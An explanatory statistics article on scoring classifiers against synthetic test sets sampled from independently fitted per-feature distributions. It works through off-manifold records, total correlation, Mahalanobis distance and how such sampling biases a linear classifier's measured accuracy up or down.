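# Testing classifiers on synthetic data sampled from fitted distributions

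## What is a test set sampled from fitted distributions?

A test set sampled from fitted distributions is artificial data used to measure how well a trained classifier performs. The tester fits a few statistical distributions to real data, draws new examples from them at random, runs the classifier on them and counts the correct answers. In the simplest version, each distribution describes a single measurement, such as a patient's weight, by its mean and variance, and the tester draws each measurement separately. This takes almost no computation and requires only the means and variances, but it discards the relations between measurements, so the classifier's score can be far below or far above its score on real data.

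### Records, features and distributions

The table below, with invented figures, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

| Patient | Height (cm) | Weight (kg) | Fasting glucose (mmol/L) | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 50 | 4.8 | no |
| 2 | 160 | 60 | 5.2 | no |
| 3 | 168 | 64 | 5.0 | no |
| 4 | 164 | 76 | 7.6 | yes |
| 5 | 172 | 80 | 8.4 | yes |
| 6 | 180 | 90 | 8.0 | yes |

Each row is a record. Height, weight and glucose are its features, and the last column is its label, which puts the patient in one of two classes. A classifier is a function that takes a record's feature values and returns a class. Training adjusts that function until its outputs match the labels of a set of example records. Since a classifier can do well on those examples by memorising them, developers set aside some labelled records before training and score the classifier only on these, which are called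 a held-out test set. If the held-out patients are a random sample of the patients the classifier will be used on, its accuracy on them (the share it classifies correctly) estimates its accuracy in use. A synthetic test set replaces that random sample with records generated by a statistical model.

The marginal distribution of a feature is its distribution taken alone. In the table, the heights have a mean of 166 cm and a standard deviation, the square root of the variance, of 9.7 cm. The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of values across all the features. Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely two features follow a straight line when plotted against each other; for height and weight here it is 0.92. Dependence is a broader term for any relation between features, which the marginal distributions do not show. Two features can have zero correlation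 and still depend on each other, for instance when one is high at both extremes of the other and low in the middle.

A record with three features can be thought of as a point in three-dimensional space. Real records seldom fill that space. The six patients' heights range from 152 to 180 cm and their weights from 50 to 90 kg, but on a plot of height against weight their points lie in a narrow band, with none near 180 cm and 50 kg. Machine-learning researchers call the region where real records lie the data manifold, using the geometric term "manifold" loosely.

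### The sampling procedure

With a separate fit for each class, the simplest procedure runs as follows.

1. Split the real records by class and compute the mean and variance of every feature within each class. For the three diabetic patients this gives a mean height of 172 cm (standard deviation 8), a mean weight of 82 kg (7.2) and a mean glucose of 8.0 mmol/L (0.4).
2. Pick a class. For each feature, draw a value from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with that class's mean and variance, and ignore the values already drawn for the other features. The diabetic class might yield 176 cm, 73 kg and 8.3 mmol/L.
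3. Attach the label, in this case "yes".
4. Repeat until the test set has the desired size and mix of classes.
5. Give the trained classifier the feature values without the labels, compare its answers with the labels, and compute the score.

In symbols, the tester draws each record of class y from the density

p(x₁, …, x_d | y) = N(x₁; μ_y1, σ²_y1) × … × N(x_d; μ_yd, σ²_yd),

where d is the number of features and μ_yj and σ²_yj are the mean and variance of feature j in class y. The product is the same thing as a multivariate normal distribution whose covariance matrix has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Mozo, González-Prieto and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic flow-based cryptomining attack generation through Generative Adversarial Networks*, built exactly this generator for two classes of network traffic, ordinary connections and connections that secretly mine cryptocurrency, with four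 features per connection. They named it the "naïve mean-based generator" and used it as a baseline for better methods.

The five steps leave several choices open. One is whether to fit the distributions to each class separately (a class-conditional fit) or to all the records at once (a pooled fit). This choice can make a large difference. The pooled glucose values in the table have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.7. About half the draws from a normal distribution with those parameters fall between 5.2 and 7.6, where the table has no patients. The class-conditional fit keeps the two groups separate, with means of 5.0 and 8.0.

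The tester must also choose the shape of each marginal. A normal distribution needs only two numbers per feature, but it has no upper or lower limit. If hospital stays average four days with a standard deviation of four days, about 16% of the normal draws will be negative. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, had the same problem with images, whose colour intensities must lie between 0 and 255. One of their remedies, independent coordinate sampling, draws each pixel from its empirical marginal distribution, meaning the values that real images of the class have at that position, and ignores the neighbouring pixels. Goncalves, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data*, did the equivalent with American cancer-registry records, where most features are categories with no meaningful mean. Empirical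 marginals preserve limits, skewed shapes and categories, but the tester needs the original column of values to use them, not just a mean and a variance.

The label can come from three places. With a class-conditional fit, it is the class whose distributions produced the record. A pooled fit supplies no class, so the tester needs a rule, such as "diabetes if fasting glucose is 7.0 or more", or a second model to label the records. The score then measures agreement with that rule or model, including its mistakes. A label from a class-conditional fit can also be wrong, because it records only which distributions the values came from, and no doctor has examined a patient with that combination of values.

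### Why people test this way

Privacy is the most common reason for using synthetic data. Hospitals cannot freely share patient records, and Goncalves and colleagues point out that even researchers with permission to see them face long delays and strict legal conditions. Mozo and colleagues describe the same obstacle in telecommunications. An operator that wants an outside supplier to build an attack detector could give the supplier synthetic traffic for training and validation, and keep its customers' traffic in-house.

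Medical articles commonly summarize their patients in a table of means and standard deviations without publishing the individual records. A reader who wants to test a classifier on that population can use the published figures directly in step 2. *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks for Electronic Health Records* (2022) mentions a related use, which is to supplement a test on one dataset with a synthetic version of a dataset from a second source when the real one is unavailable.

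Testers may also use synthetic data because their real test set is small. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of almost five percentage points with 40 held-out patients, but only 0.3 points with 10,000 synthetic patients. This overstates the improvement, because the smaller error applies to accuracy on the fitted distribution, which the tester may have estimated from the same 40 patients.

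The shortage is worse for rare classes. In the traffic that Mozo and colleagues collected, each experiment produced about 4,000 samples of cryptomining and 400,000 of normal traffic, and many diseases are far rarer than that among the patients of a single hospital. A class-conditional generator can produce as many samples of the rare class as the tester wants. Mozo and colleagues suggest that defenders could probe a detector by sending it many different synthetic samples of one type of attack, though they have in mind a more complex generator than independent normal distributions.

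### The maximum-entropy argument

Independent normal sampling may look like mere convenience, but there is a principled argument for it. It starts from entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a density p the entropy is

h(p) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx,

and a wide, featureless distribution has more of it than a narrow one. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that anyone who reasons from partial information should use the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that agree with the information. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, quotes his reason: this distribution is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other choice would build in a regularity for which there is no evidence.

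Suppose now that a tester knows the mean and variance of each feature and nothing else. The argument has two steps.

For a single feature, the normal density has the greatest entropy h of all densities on the whole number line with a given variance (The Book of Statistical Proofs, *Maximum entropy distribution*). To see why, let g be the normal density and f any other density with the same mean and variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(f/g) under f, is never negative, so h(f) ≤ −∫ f(x) log g(x) dx. Because log g(x) is a quadratic function of x, its average under f depends only on f's mean and variance. These are the same as g's, so the right-hand side equals h(g), and therefore h(f) ≤ h(g).

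The other step combines the features into a joint distribution. The entropy of a joint distribution is at most the sum of the entropies of its marginals, and it equals that sum only if the features are independent. *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) notes that infinitely many joint distributions share any given set of marginals. The product of the marginals has the greatest entropy among them. Together, the two steps give independent normals.

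The conclusion holds only for the information it was derived from. *On entropy, entropy-like quantities, and applications* (2022) shows that no maximum-entropy density exists if the tester knows only the mean of a feature that can take any value, and that in general none exists if the tester knows the first three moments (which adds the skewness). Knowing a correlation also changes the answer. For normal marginals with given correlations, *Maximum Entropy distributions of correlated variables with prespecified marginals* (2012) derives a multivariate normal with those same correlations. The argument therefore supports sampling height and weight separately when the tester has only a published table of means and standard deviations, but not when the tester has the records and could easily compute the correlation of 0.92 between them.

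A second weakness is that the choice of basic possibilities may be arbitrary and yet affect the inferences, an older and more philosophical objection that Williamson reports. In a table of data, this problem arises from the choice of columns. Suppose the clinic had recorded height and body-mass index (weight divided by the square of height) instead of height and weight. Fitting independent normals to height and body-mass index makes taller synthetic patients tend to be heavier, while fitting them to height and weight does not. Each model is the least committed choice for its own columns. Williamson's answer is to use the possibilities that one's language can express, because languages evolve to represent the world efficiently. That hardly settles this case, because either pair of columns would be ordinary in a clinic.

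The maximum entropy argument is about what to assume in ignorance, and it does not guarantee realistic records. Sampling that assumes nothing about how sex and diagnosis are related can produce female patients with prostate cancer, which Goncalves and colleagues give as an example of a record that good synthetic data should not contain. They include independent sampling in their comparison only as a simple baseline. Belrose and colleagues do adopt maximum entropy as their principle, but their goal is not realism. They use it to remove everything from the images except the simplest statistics and test whether a trained network can still classify what remains.

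### Training on real data and testing on synthetic data, or the reverse

Much of the literature on synthetic data trains a classifier on synthetic records and tests it on real ones. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, named this "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real" (usually shortened to TSTR). It tests whether synthetic data can replace real data in training. Mozo and colleagues used their naïve generator this way to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They scored it on real traffic by the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed attacks against false alarms. The forest scored 0.962 when trained on real traffic and 0.732 when trained on independent normal draws. *Synthetic Time Series Generation via Complex Networks* (2026) also uses this method, with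 a test set of 1,100 real time series and an all-real experiment for comparison. The result depends on the classifier as well as the data. *Synthetic Data* (2020) cautions that logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features, may do equally well with real and synthetic training data while a random forest does much worse with the synthetic.

In the reverse case, "Train on Real, Test on Synthetic" (TRTS), a classifier is trained on real records and scored on artificial ones. Hyland and colleagues also defined TRTS, and used it to judge their generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is a pair of neural networks, one that produces artificial data and one that learns to tell it from real data. On images of handwritten digits, a classifier scored 0.991 when trained and tested on real images, 0.975 when trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones,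 and 0.988 when trained on real images and tested on synthetic ones.

Hyland and colleagues considered TRTS the less interesting of the two because it cannot detect a lack of variety. A generator that repeated a single perfect image of each digit would get a nearly perfect TRTS score, although a classifier trained on its output would learn very little about handwriting. High TRTS accuracy shows that the synthetic records are easy to classify, which they can be without resembling the real ones. This counts against the interpretation in *Exploring the Impact of Synthetic Data on Human Gesture Recognition Tasks* (2024), which treats high TRTS accuracy as a sign that synthetic data closely resemble real data.

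A TRTS score depends on both the classifier and the records, so a low score may be due to either. Hyland and colleagues could use their score to judge the generator because they already knew that the classifier did well on real digits. To judge the classifier, a tester has to assume that the records are sound, and nothing in the procedure supports that assumption when each feature is sampled from its own mean and variance.

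## Why do independently sampled records fall off the data manifold?

An off-manifold record is a synthetic record that lies outside the data manifold. Some contain an absurd value, such as a negative weight, that anyone scanning the column would notice. More often, each value is ordinary but the combination is very rare or impossible. Several different faults produce these records, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

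### Lost correlation

Suppose a clinic treats both children and adults, and a tester fits separate distributions to age and height. An age of four and a height of 180 cm are both ordinary in this clinic, so the sampler will occasionally produce a four-year-old who is 180 cm tall.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, criticize the common practice of measuring how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's column among the records and seeing how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling a column breaks its links to all the others. In their example, a table contains sex and pregnancy, and shuffling either column makes men as likely as women to be recorded as pregnant.

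Hooker and Mentch also plotted two numerical features with a correlation of 0.9, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, before and after shuffling one of them. The original points lay along the diagonal of the square, and the shuffled points filled the whole square. With only two features, shuffling one has the same effect as drawing both independently from their empirical marginals, so the plot also illustrates independent sampling.

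Belrose and colleagues describe what independent sampling loses in terms of moments, which are averages of powers and products of the features. Independent draws from empirical marginals preserve every moment of a single feature, such as the average of x₁² or x₁³, but generally not the mixed moments, such as the average of x₁x₂. A normal distribution fitted to each feature preserves only its mean and variance. When there are many features, almost all moments beyond the means are mixed. Ten features have 10 variances and 45 covariances, and 81 features have 81 variances and 3,240 covariances.

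### Broken rules

Besides correlations, which allow exceptions, many tables have rules that hold for every record. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes equations between numerical columns, linear inequalities, and logical dependencies, where the value in one column limits the values possible in another.

A hospital record with three nights in intensive care, four on an ordinary ward and a total stay of nine nights is inconsistent, because the two parts add up to seven. If the tester draws all three numbers independently from continuous distributions, the probability that the total equals the sum of its parts is zero.

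*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an inequality that records must satisfy, which is that a patient's lowest recorded haemoglobin level can't exceed the highest. If the lowest level averages 11 g/dl across patients and the highest averages 13, each with a standard deviation of 2, independent normal draws violate this inequality in 24% of records.

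The Adult census table, a standard test case in machine learning, records each person's education twice, as a label and as a number of years. Each label corresponds to one number of years, so only 16 pairs of values occur. If the 16 labels were equally common, sampling the two columns independently would produce a matching pair in one record out of 16, and unequal frequencies would raise that share somewhat. Generators that model all the columns together can also produce mismatched pairs. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) reports that one such generator, TabTreeFormer, did so in 61% of 32,561 generated rows, while another, TabDiff, did so in only 0.19%.

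Other comparisons of joint generators have had similar results. Stoian and colleagues tested five generators on six tables. For one table, every record from one of the generators broke at least one rule. *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Long, Xu and Brintrup, 2025) found that generators trained on an industrial dataset often broke geographical hierarchies and chronological order. In *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025), one rule was that every house in two particular postcodes costs more than $400,000, and standard generators often broke it.

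Restoring the correlations would make the sampled records satisfy only some of the rules. A multivariate normal distribution with the full covariance matrix keeps the total stay equal to the sum of its parts, because the difference between them has zero variance in the real data and hence in the fitted distribution. But it does not guarantee that the lowest haemoglobin level stays below the highest, and it cannot represent education labels.

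Records are also less likely to satisfy every rule when a table has more of them. *TabularBench* (2024) assembled five real classification tables and counted the rules between their features. A table of intensive-care patients had 31 rules for 186 features, and one of network traffic had 360 rules for 756 features. If a generator broke each of 31 rules independently in 5% of records, about 20% of its records would satisfy them all. Real rules often share columns, so violations will tend to occur together and the true figure will differ.

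### Wrong shapes for single features

*A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) lists negative stock levels among the impossible values in synthetic business data, similar to the negative hospital stays in the earlier example. Even when few values in each column are impossible, many records may contain one. If each of 50 independently sampled features has a 2% chance of falling outside its bounds, 64% of the records will have at least one impossible value.

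Draws from a normal distribution also fall between the values that a feature can take. A patient may have had two or three pregnancies but not 2.4, and a smoking column coded 0 for no and 1 for yes will contain values such as 0.6. Rounding and clipping make the values valid but do not correct the distribution. Setting the negative hospital stays to zero, for example, leaves 16% of the patients with a stay of exactly zero days.

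A normal distribution fitted to a skewed feature also misstates how common values are within the feature's bounds. Suppose household incomes have a mean and a standard deviation of $60,000 and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Half the households earn less than about $42,000, and 1.9% earn more than $240,000. In the fitted normal distribution, half earn less than $60,000 and only 0.13% earn more than $240,000.

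A normal distribution fits a feature with two peaks even worse. For example, half of a clinic's diabetic patients might have type 1 diabetes, diagnosed at about age 12, and half type 2, diagnosed at about 55, with a standard deviation of five years in each group. Only about 2% of the real patients would have been diagnosed between the ages of 22 and 45. A normal distribution fitted to the whole diabetic class would put 40% of synthetic patients in that range, many of them close to 33, where the clinic has almost nobody. Sampling from the empirical marginal avoids this error but doesn't preserve the relations between features.

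### Pooled fits

A normal curve fitted to both classes at once puts records in the gap between them, as it did with the six patients' glucose values. Sampling features independently also creates records that mix values from the two classes. Suppose the clinic records HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, as well as glucose, and that each completely separates the diabetic patients from the others. The tester draws each independently from its pooled empirical marginal, so neither column contains a value from the gap. But if the classes are of equal size, half the synthetic patients will combine a diabetic value of one with a healthy value of the other, such as a fasting glucose of 4.9 mmol/L with an HbA1c of 8.5%. With ten such features, only one in 512 synthetic records would have all its values from the same class.

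A class-conditional fit prevents this mixing. It leaves the loss of correlation within each class, which can be measured.

### The information lost

Total correlation measures how much a joint distribution differs from the product of its marginals, which is the distribution that independent sampling uses. As Rowe and Day (2019), in *The Sampling Distribution of the Total Correlation for Multivariate Gaussian Random Variables*, define it, it is the sum of the entropies of the single features minus the entropy of all of them together:

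T = h(X₁) + … + h(X_d) − h(X).

This average over real records is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, so it is zero if the features are independent and positive otherwise.

For normal data it has a short formula, which *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) derives from the entropies. First rescale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, which does not change T. The covariance matrix is then the correlation matrix R, with ones on the diagonal and the correlations elsewhere. The joint entropy is

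h(X) = ½ ln[(2πe)^d det R],

and each single feature has entropy ½ ln(2πe). The d single entropies add up to ½ ln[(2πe)^d], which cancels against the same term in h(X), leaving

T = −½ ln det R.

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

*Sharp Berry–Esseen Bounds for the Log Determinant* (Zhao, 2026) explains the determinant geometrically, as the squared volume of a box with slanted sides whose edges are the standardized columns of data. A value near one means the columns are almost at right angles, and a value near zero means some are almost redundant. The determinant also gives the relative volume of the regions that real and synthetic records fill. If the data are normal, contours of equal density are ellipsoids for the correlated real records and spheres for the independent synthetic ones, and the ellipsoid has √(det R) = e^(−T) times the volume of the corresponding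 sphere. For two features with correlation 0.9, det R is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, T is 0.83 nats, and the ellipse has 44% of the circle's area.

### The distance from the real distribution

Total correlation does not directly show how far a synthetic record lies from the real ones. The Mahalanobis distance does, by measuring the distance from the mean relative to the spread of the real data in each direction. For a standardized record z its square is

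M² = zᵀR⁻¹z = Σᵢⱼ (R⁻¹)ᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ.

To find its average, replace each product zᵢzⱼ by its expected value. In real data this is the correlation Rᵢⱼ, so the mean of M² is trace(R⁻¹R), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. R⁻¹R is the identity matrix, with d ones on its diagonal, and the mean is d. In independently sampled data the expected product is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Only the diagonal terms remain:

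mean M² of synthetic records = trace(R⁻¹).

The derivation uses only means, variances and correlations, so this average holds whether or not the data are normal.

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the jth diagonal entry of R⁻¹ equals 1/(1 − qⱼ), where qⱼ is the share of feature j's variance that a linear regression on the other features explains. This is the feature's variance inflation factor, which statisticians use to measure how much correlation between features destabilizes the weights of a regression. It is 1 for a feature uncorrelated with the rest and grows without limit as qⱼ approaches 1. The mean squared distance of the synthetic records is thus the sum of the features' variance inflation factors, and it exceeds d whenever any two features are correlated.

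*The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (2026) gives the factor for two features as 1/(1 − r²), where r is their correlation. For r = 0.9 it is 5.26, and the two features' factors add up to 10.5. The real points form a band along the diagonal, with a variance of 1.9 along it and 0.1 across it, while independently sampled points have a variance of 1 in every direction. The sampled points' spread along the band therefore contributes 1/1.9 = 0.5 to their mean squared distance, and their spread across it contributes 1/0.1 = 10. Almost all the excess comes from records on either side of the band.

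For ten features with all pairwise correlations equal to 0.9, R has variance 9.1 in one direction and 0.1 in each of the other nine. The trace of its inverse is 1/9.1 + 9/0.1 = 90.1.

| | Two features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean M² of real records | 2 | 10 |
| Mean M² of independently sampled records | 10.5 | 90.1 |
| Value of M² below which 99% of real records lie | 9.2 | 23.2 |
| Synthetic records above that value | about 35% | about 99% |
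| Total correlation (nats) | 0.83 | 9.26 |
| Volume of real region relative to synthetic | 0.44 | 0.0001 |

The 99% limits, the shares beyond them and the last two rows assume normally distributed data. With the same correlation between every pair of features, going from two features to ten raises the share of synthetic records outside the real region from about a third to nearly all.

The two measures are connected. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) derives total correlation from the general formula for the divergence between two normal distributions. That formula contains a trace, which in this case equals d and cancels. If the average runs over synthetic records instead of real ones, the trace becomes trace(R⁻¹) and the divergence is

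½[trace(R⁻¹) − d + ln det R].

This is 3.4 nats for the two-feature example, four times the total correlation, and 30.8 nats for the ten-feature example, more than three times the total correlation. A synthetic test set contains only synthetic records, so this is the relevant measure rather than the total correlation.

Correlations above 0.9 occur in real data. Sharma and colleagues analysed a table of 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features, most of them summaries of the same few properties, such as the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass. One feature had a variance inflation factor of about 10,000, so independently sampled materials would have a mean squared distance of more than 10,000, compared with 81 for real ones. If one feature is an exact linear combination of others, as the total hospital stay is, R has no inverse. For normal data, the total correlation is then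 infinite, and almost every independently sampled record lies outside the space that real records can occupy.

### Why distance from the mean is the wrong criterion

Independently sampled records have the same mean squared distance from the average patient as real records when the distance is not adjusted for correlation, so this distance is a weak basis for rejecting synthetic records. The squared distance is the sum of the squared standardized features. Each feature has a variance of 1 in both kinds of record, so the mean squared distance is d, the number of features, for both.

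In a population where height and weight have a correlation of 0.9, suppose one patient is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in both, and another is 1.5 above in height and 1.5 below in weight. They are equally far from the mean on each variable, but the first has a squared Mahalanobis distance (M²) of 2.4 and the second has one of 45. If the data are normal, patients like the second are nearly two billion times rarer than patients like the first.

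In many dimensions, even real records are far from the mean. With 100 independent standardized features, the distance is about √100 = 10, and almost every record lies between 8 and 12. The density is greatest at the mean, but the region close to it has so little volume that it contains practically no records. Belrose and colleagues note that nearly all samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution lie close to the surface of an ellipsoid around the mean. Even with ten independent normal features, only about one patient in 15,000 is within half a standard deviation of average on all ten.

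A record close to the mean is therefore not necessarily realistic, and one with every feature exactly average would be unusual. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for correlation, but it still measures from one centre, as if the data formed a single cloud. In the pooled glucose data, M² is zero at the centre, 6.5 mmol/L, but no patients have that glucose level.

### What counts as the manifold

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, like the surface of a sphere. Few tables have data that lie on a single manifold. An equation between numerical columns confines the records to a surface with one fewer dimension, but an inequality only cuts off part of the space. Categories split the space into separate slices, such as one for each of the 16 education levels.

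A correlation short of ±1 does not confine records to a surface. Normal data with a correlation of 0.9 have a positive density everywhere, so no combination of values is strictly impossible, and the analyst has to choose where the "manifold" ends. The 99% ellipse is one conventional choice, and it excludes one real record in a hundred. For tables, "off the manifold" is best read as "where real records are extremely rare or impossible". Which records are rare depends on the population, so an 80-year-old patient is off the manifold of a children's hospital but ordinary elsewhere.

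### When independent sampling does little harm

Class-conditional independent sampling draws from the real distribution if the features are independent within each class and the marginals have the right shape. The features can still be correlated across the whole table, provided that correlation arises only because the classes have different means, which a class-conditional fit keeps. Independent sampling loses any correlation within a class, which can be higher than the overall correlation. In the table of six patients, height and weight have a correlation of 0.92 overall but 0.97 within each class.

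Sampling features independently distorts the data only slightly when correlations are weak. With ten normal features and all correlations at 0.1, the mean squared distance is 10.5 for synthetic records and 10 for real ones, and fewer than 2% of synthetic records fall outside the region that holds 99% of real ones. With correlations at 0.3, the mean rises to 13.1 and the share outside to about 7%. The distortion also grows with the number of features. With all correlations at 0.1, the total correlation is 0.15 nats for ten features and 4.0 nats for a hundred.

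Small samples make these quantities hard to estimate. Rowe and Day point out that total correlation computed from a sample will usually be positive even if the features are independent. Their formula gives an average of about 0.2 nats for ten independent normal features and 100 records. Zhao notes that the determinant is zero whenever there are at least as many features as records. Three diabetic patients with three features each are too few to estimate either measure.

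Low correlations do not prove independence either, because features can depend on one another in ways that correlation misses. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent and each is "yes" half the time, and a third is "yes" exactly when the first two differ. Every pair of features is then independent, so every correlation is zero and trace(R⁻¹) is 3, the same as for real records, but half of the independently sampled records are impossible.

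## Does a classifier score higher or lower on such records?

A classifier can score higher or lower on such records, because removing the correlations between features can make two classes easier or harder to separate, depending on how the classifier combines the features. For a linear classifier and normally distributed data, a short formula gives the accuracy on real records and on records whose features are sampled independently, and therefore the size and direction of the error.

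### The accuracy of a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose two classes are equally common, and their records follow multivariate normal distributions with mean vectors μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Let Δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the means. The classifier assigns a record x to class 1 if the weighted sum w·x is above w·(μ₀ + μ₁)/2, the midpoint between the two classes' mean sums.

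A weighted sum of jointly normal features is itself normal. In class 1 it has mean w·μ₁ and variance

wᵀΣw = Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ.

The mean lies w·Δ/2 above the threshold. The classifier is right about a class 1 record if the weighted sum falls short of its mean by less than that amount. Class 0 is the mirror image, so the overall accuracy is

accuracy on real records = Φ( w·Δ / 2√(wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is less than z.

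Class-conditional independent sampling keeps the means and variances and sets every covariance to zero. If D is the diagonal part of Σ, then

accuracy on synthetic records = Φ( w·Δ / 2√(wᵀDw) ).

Only the variances of the weighted sum differ, and the difference is

wᵀΣw − wᵀDw = Σ_{i≠j} wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ.

If this is positive, the weighted sums of real records are more spread out than those of synthetic ones, so the real classes overlap more and the synthetic accuracy is too high. If it is negative, the synthetic accuracy is too low. Both results assume that the classifier beats guessing, so that w·Δ is positive. Two positively correlated features contribute a positive term if their weights have the same sign and a negative term if the signs differ. Reversing a feature's scale makes no difference, because its weight and its covariances with the other features all change sign.

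The correlation matrix limits the size of the error. Once the features are standardized, the ratio of wᵀΣw to wᵀDw lies between the smallest and largest variances of the real data in any direction. For ten features with all correlations equal to 0.9, these variances are 0.1 and 9.1. The number inside Φ can therefore be from 0.32 to 3.0 times as large for synthetic records as for real ones.

If the threshold is different, or each class has its own covariance matrix, the same calculation works for each class separately, and the direction of the error can differ between classes. For example, a classifier designed to avoid false alarms might have a threshold above the mean of the diabetic class, so it misses more than half of the diabetic patients. A wider spread puts more of these patients above the threshold, so a positive sum makes the synthetic accuracy for that class too low.

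### Redundant features inflate the accuracy

Suppose each of ten features has a variance of 1, a mean difference of 1 between the classes and a correlation of 0.9 with every other feature. If the classifier gives each feature a weight of 1, w·Δ is 10. The variance of the weighted sum is 91 in real records (ten variances of 1 plus 90 covariances of 0.9) and 10 in synthetic records, where the covariances are zero.

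- Real records: Φ(10 / 2√91) = Φ(0.524) = 70.0%
- Synthetic records: Φ(10 / 2√10) = Φ(1.581) = 94.3%

Any one of these features alone would give 69.1% accuracy. The other nine add less than a percentage point on real records because they mostly repeat the same information. Sampling each feature independently removes this repetition, so their errors average out on synthetic records. With 100 such features, the accuracy would be 70.1% on real records and above 99.9999% on synthetic ones.

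Because the ten features are interchangeable, equal weights are best, and no classifier could exceed 70.0% accuracy on the real records. Accuracy on the synthetic records is 94.3%. Tables in which many columns summarize the same few properties, as in the superconductor data, are prone to this overestimate.

### Corrections between features make it collapse

Now suppose a disease raises patients' weight by one standard deviation and does not affect their height. Within each class, weight and height have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With weight as the first feature, Δ is (1, 0).

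The best weights for normal classes with a shared covariance are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. This rule is called Fisher's linear discriminant. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, describe it as the difference between the class means, rotated by the inverse of the within-class covariance. Here it gives weights of 1 for body weight and −0.9 for height, so the classifier measures whether patients are heavy for their height.

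The variance of the weighted sum is 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 in real records and 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 in synthetic ones.

- Real records: Φ(1 / 2√0.19) = Φ(1.147) = 87.4%
- Synthetic records: Φ(1 / 2√1.81) = Φ(0.372) = 64.5%

Height has the same distribution in both classes, but it explains most of the variation in weight that has nothing to do with the disease. In the synthetic patients, height is unrelated to weight, so adjusting weight for height only adds noise.

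### The worse classifier can win

A classifier that used only weight would be Φ(1/2) = 69.1% accurate on both kinds of record, because it would not use the correlation.

| Classifier | Real records | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and height, best weights | 87.4% | 64.5% |
| Weight only | 69.1% | 69.1% |

The classifier that uses height is 18 percentage points better on real patients and almost five points worse on synthetic ones. A tester who chose between them on synthetic data would pick the wrong one, and generating more records would only make the tester more confident in that choice. A flawed test set can mislead even when it is used only to compare models, because its bias can differ between them. Here the bias is 23 points for one model and zero for the other.

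Equal accuracy on real and synthetic records also does not show that the synthetic ones are realistic. The weight-only classifier is equally accurate on both, although many of the synthetic patients have nearly impossible combinations of height and weight. Accuracy can be equal even when a classifier uses every feature. For example, if three features have equal variances and equal pairwise correlations, the covariance terms cancel in the variance of a linear classifier's score when its weights are 2, 2 and −1.

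### Classes that differ only in their combinations

Independent sampling sometimes removes the whole difference between the classes. Suppose records have two yes-or-no features, all four combinations are equally common, and a record belongs to class 1 if exactly one of its features is "yes". This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. A classifier that applies the rule is right about every real record.

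Within each class, each feature is "yes" half the time, so the classes have identical marginals and the sampler draws both from the same distribution, in which all four combinations are equally likely. Any classifier therefore assigns the same expected fraction, a, of each class to class 1. It is right about a fraction a of class 1 and 1 − a of class 0, which averages to an expected accuracy of 50%, even for a classifier that is perfect on the original data.

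The same thing happens with numerical features. Suppose two features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, with a correlation of 0.9 in one class and −0.9 in the other. The best rule checks whether the two values have the same sign, and correctly classifies about 85.6% of real records and 50% of synthetic ones. An accuracy near 50% on independently sampled data may mean that the classifier is useless or that the sampling has removed the relationships between features that it relies on.

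### Why naive Bayes is the best rule on these records

For any distribution of records, the most accurate classifier picks the class y that maximizes p(y) p(x | y), the class's frequency times the record's density within that class. When each feature is sampled independently within a class, that density is the product of the single-feature densities.

Naive Bayes estimates each feature's distribution separately within each class, multiplies the densities and picks the class with the larger product. It assumes that features are independent within each class, which is usually false for real data but exactly true for records whose features are sampled separately from the same fitted distributions. If the mix of classes is also the same, no other classifier can have a higher expected accuracy on these records, though one may score higher on a finite test set by luck.

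If the two classes are normal with equal variances, taking logarithms turns naive Bayes into a linear classifier with coefficients Δⱼ/σⱼ². In the height and weight example, the coefficients are 1 for weight and 0 for height. The weight-only classifier was therefore naive Bayes, so it was bound to score highest on the synthetic patients.

The best possible accuracy also changes:

- Real records: Φ( ½√(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) )
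- Synthetic records: Φ( ½√(Σⱼ Δⱼ²/σⱼ²) )

For the ten redundant features, independent sampling raises the limit from 70.0% to 94.3%. For height and weight, it lowers the limit from 87.4% to 69.1%, so no classifier, however well trained, could score above 69.1% on the synthetic patients.

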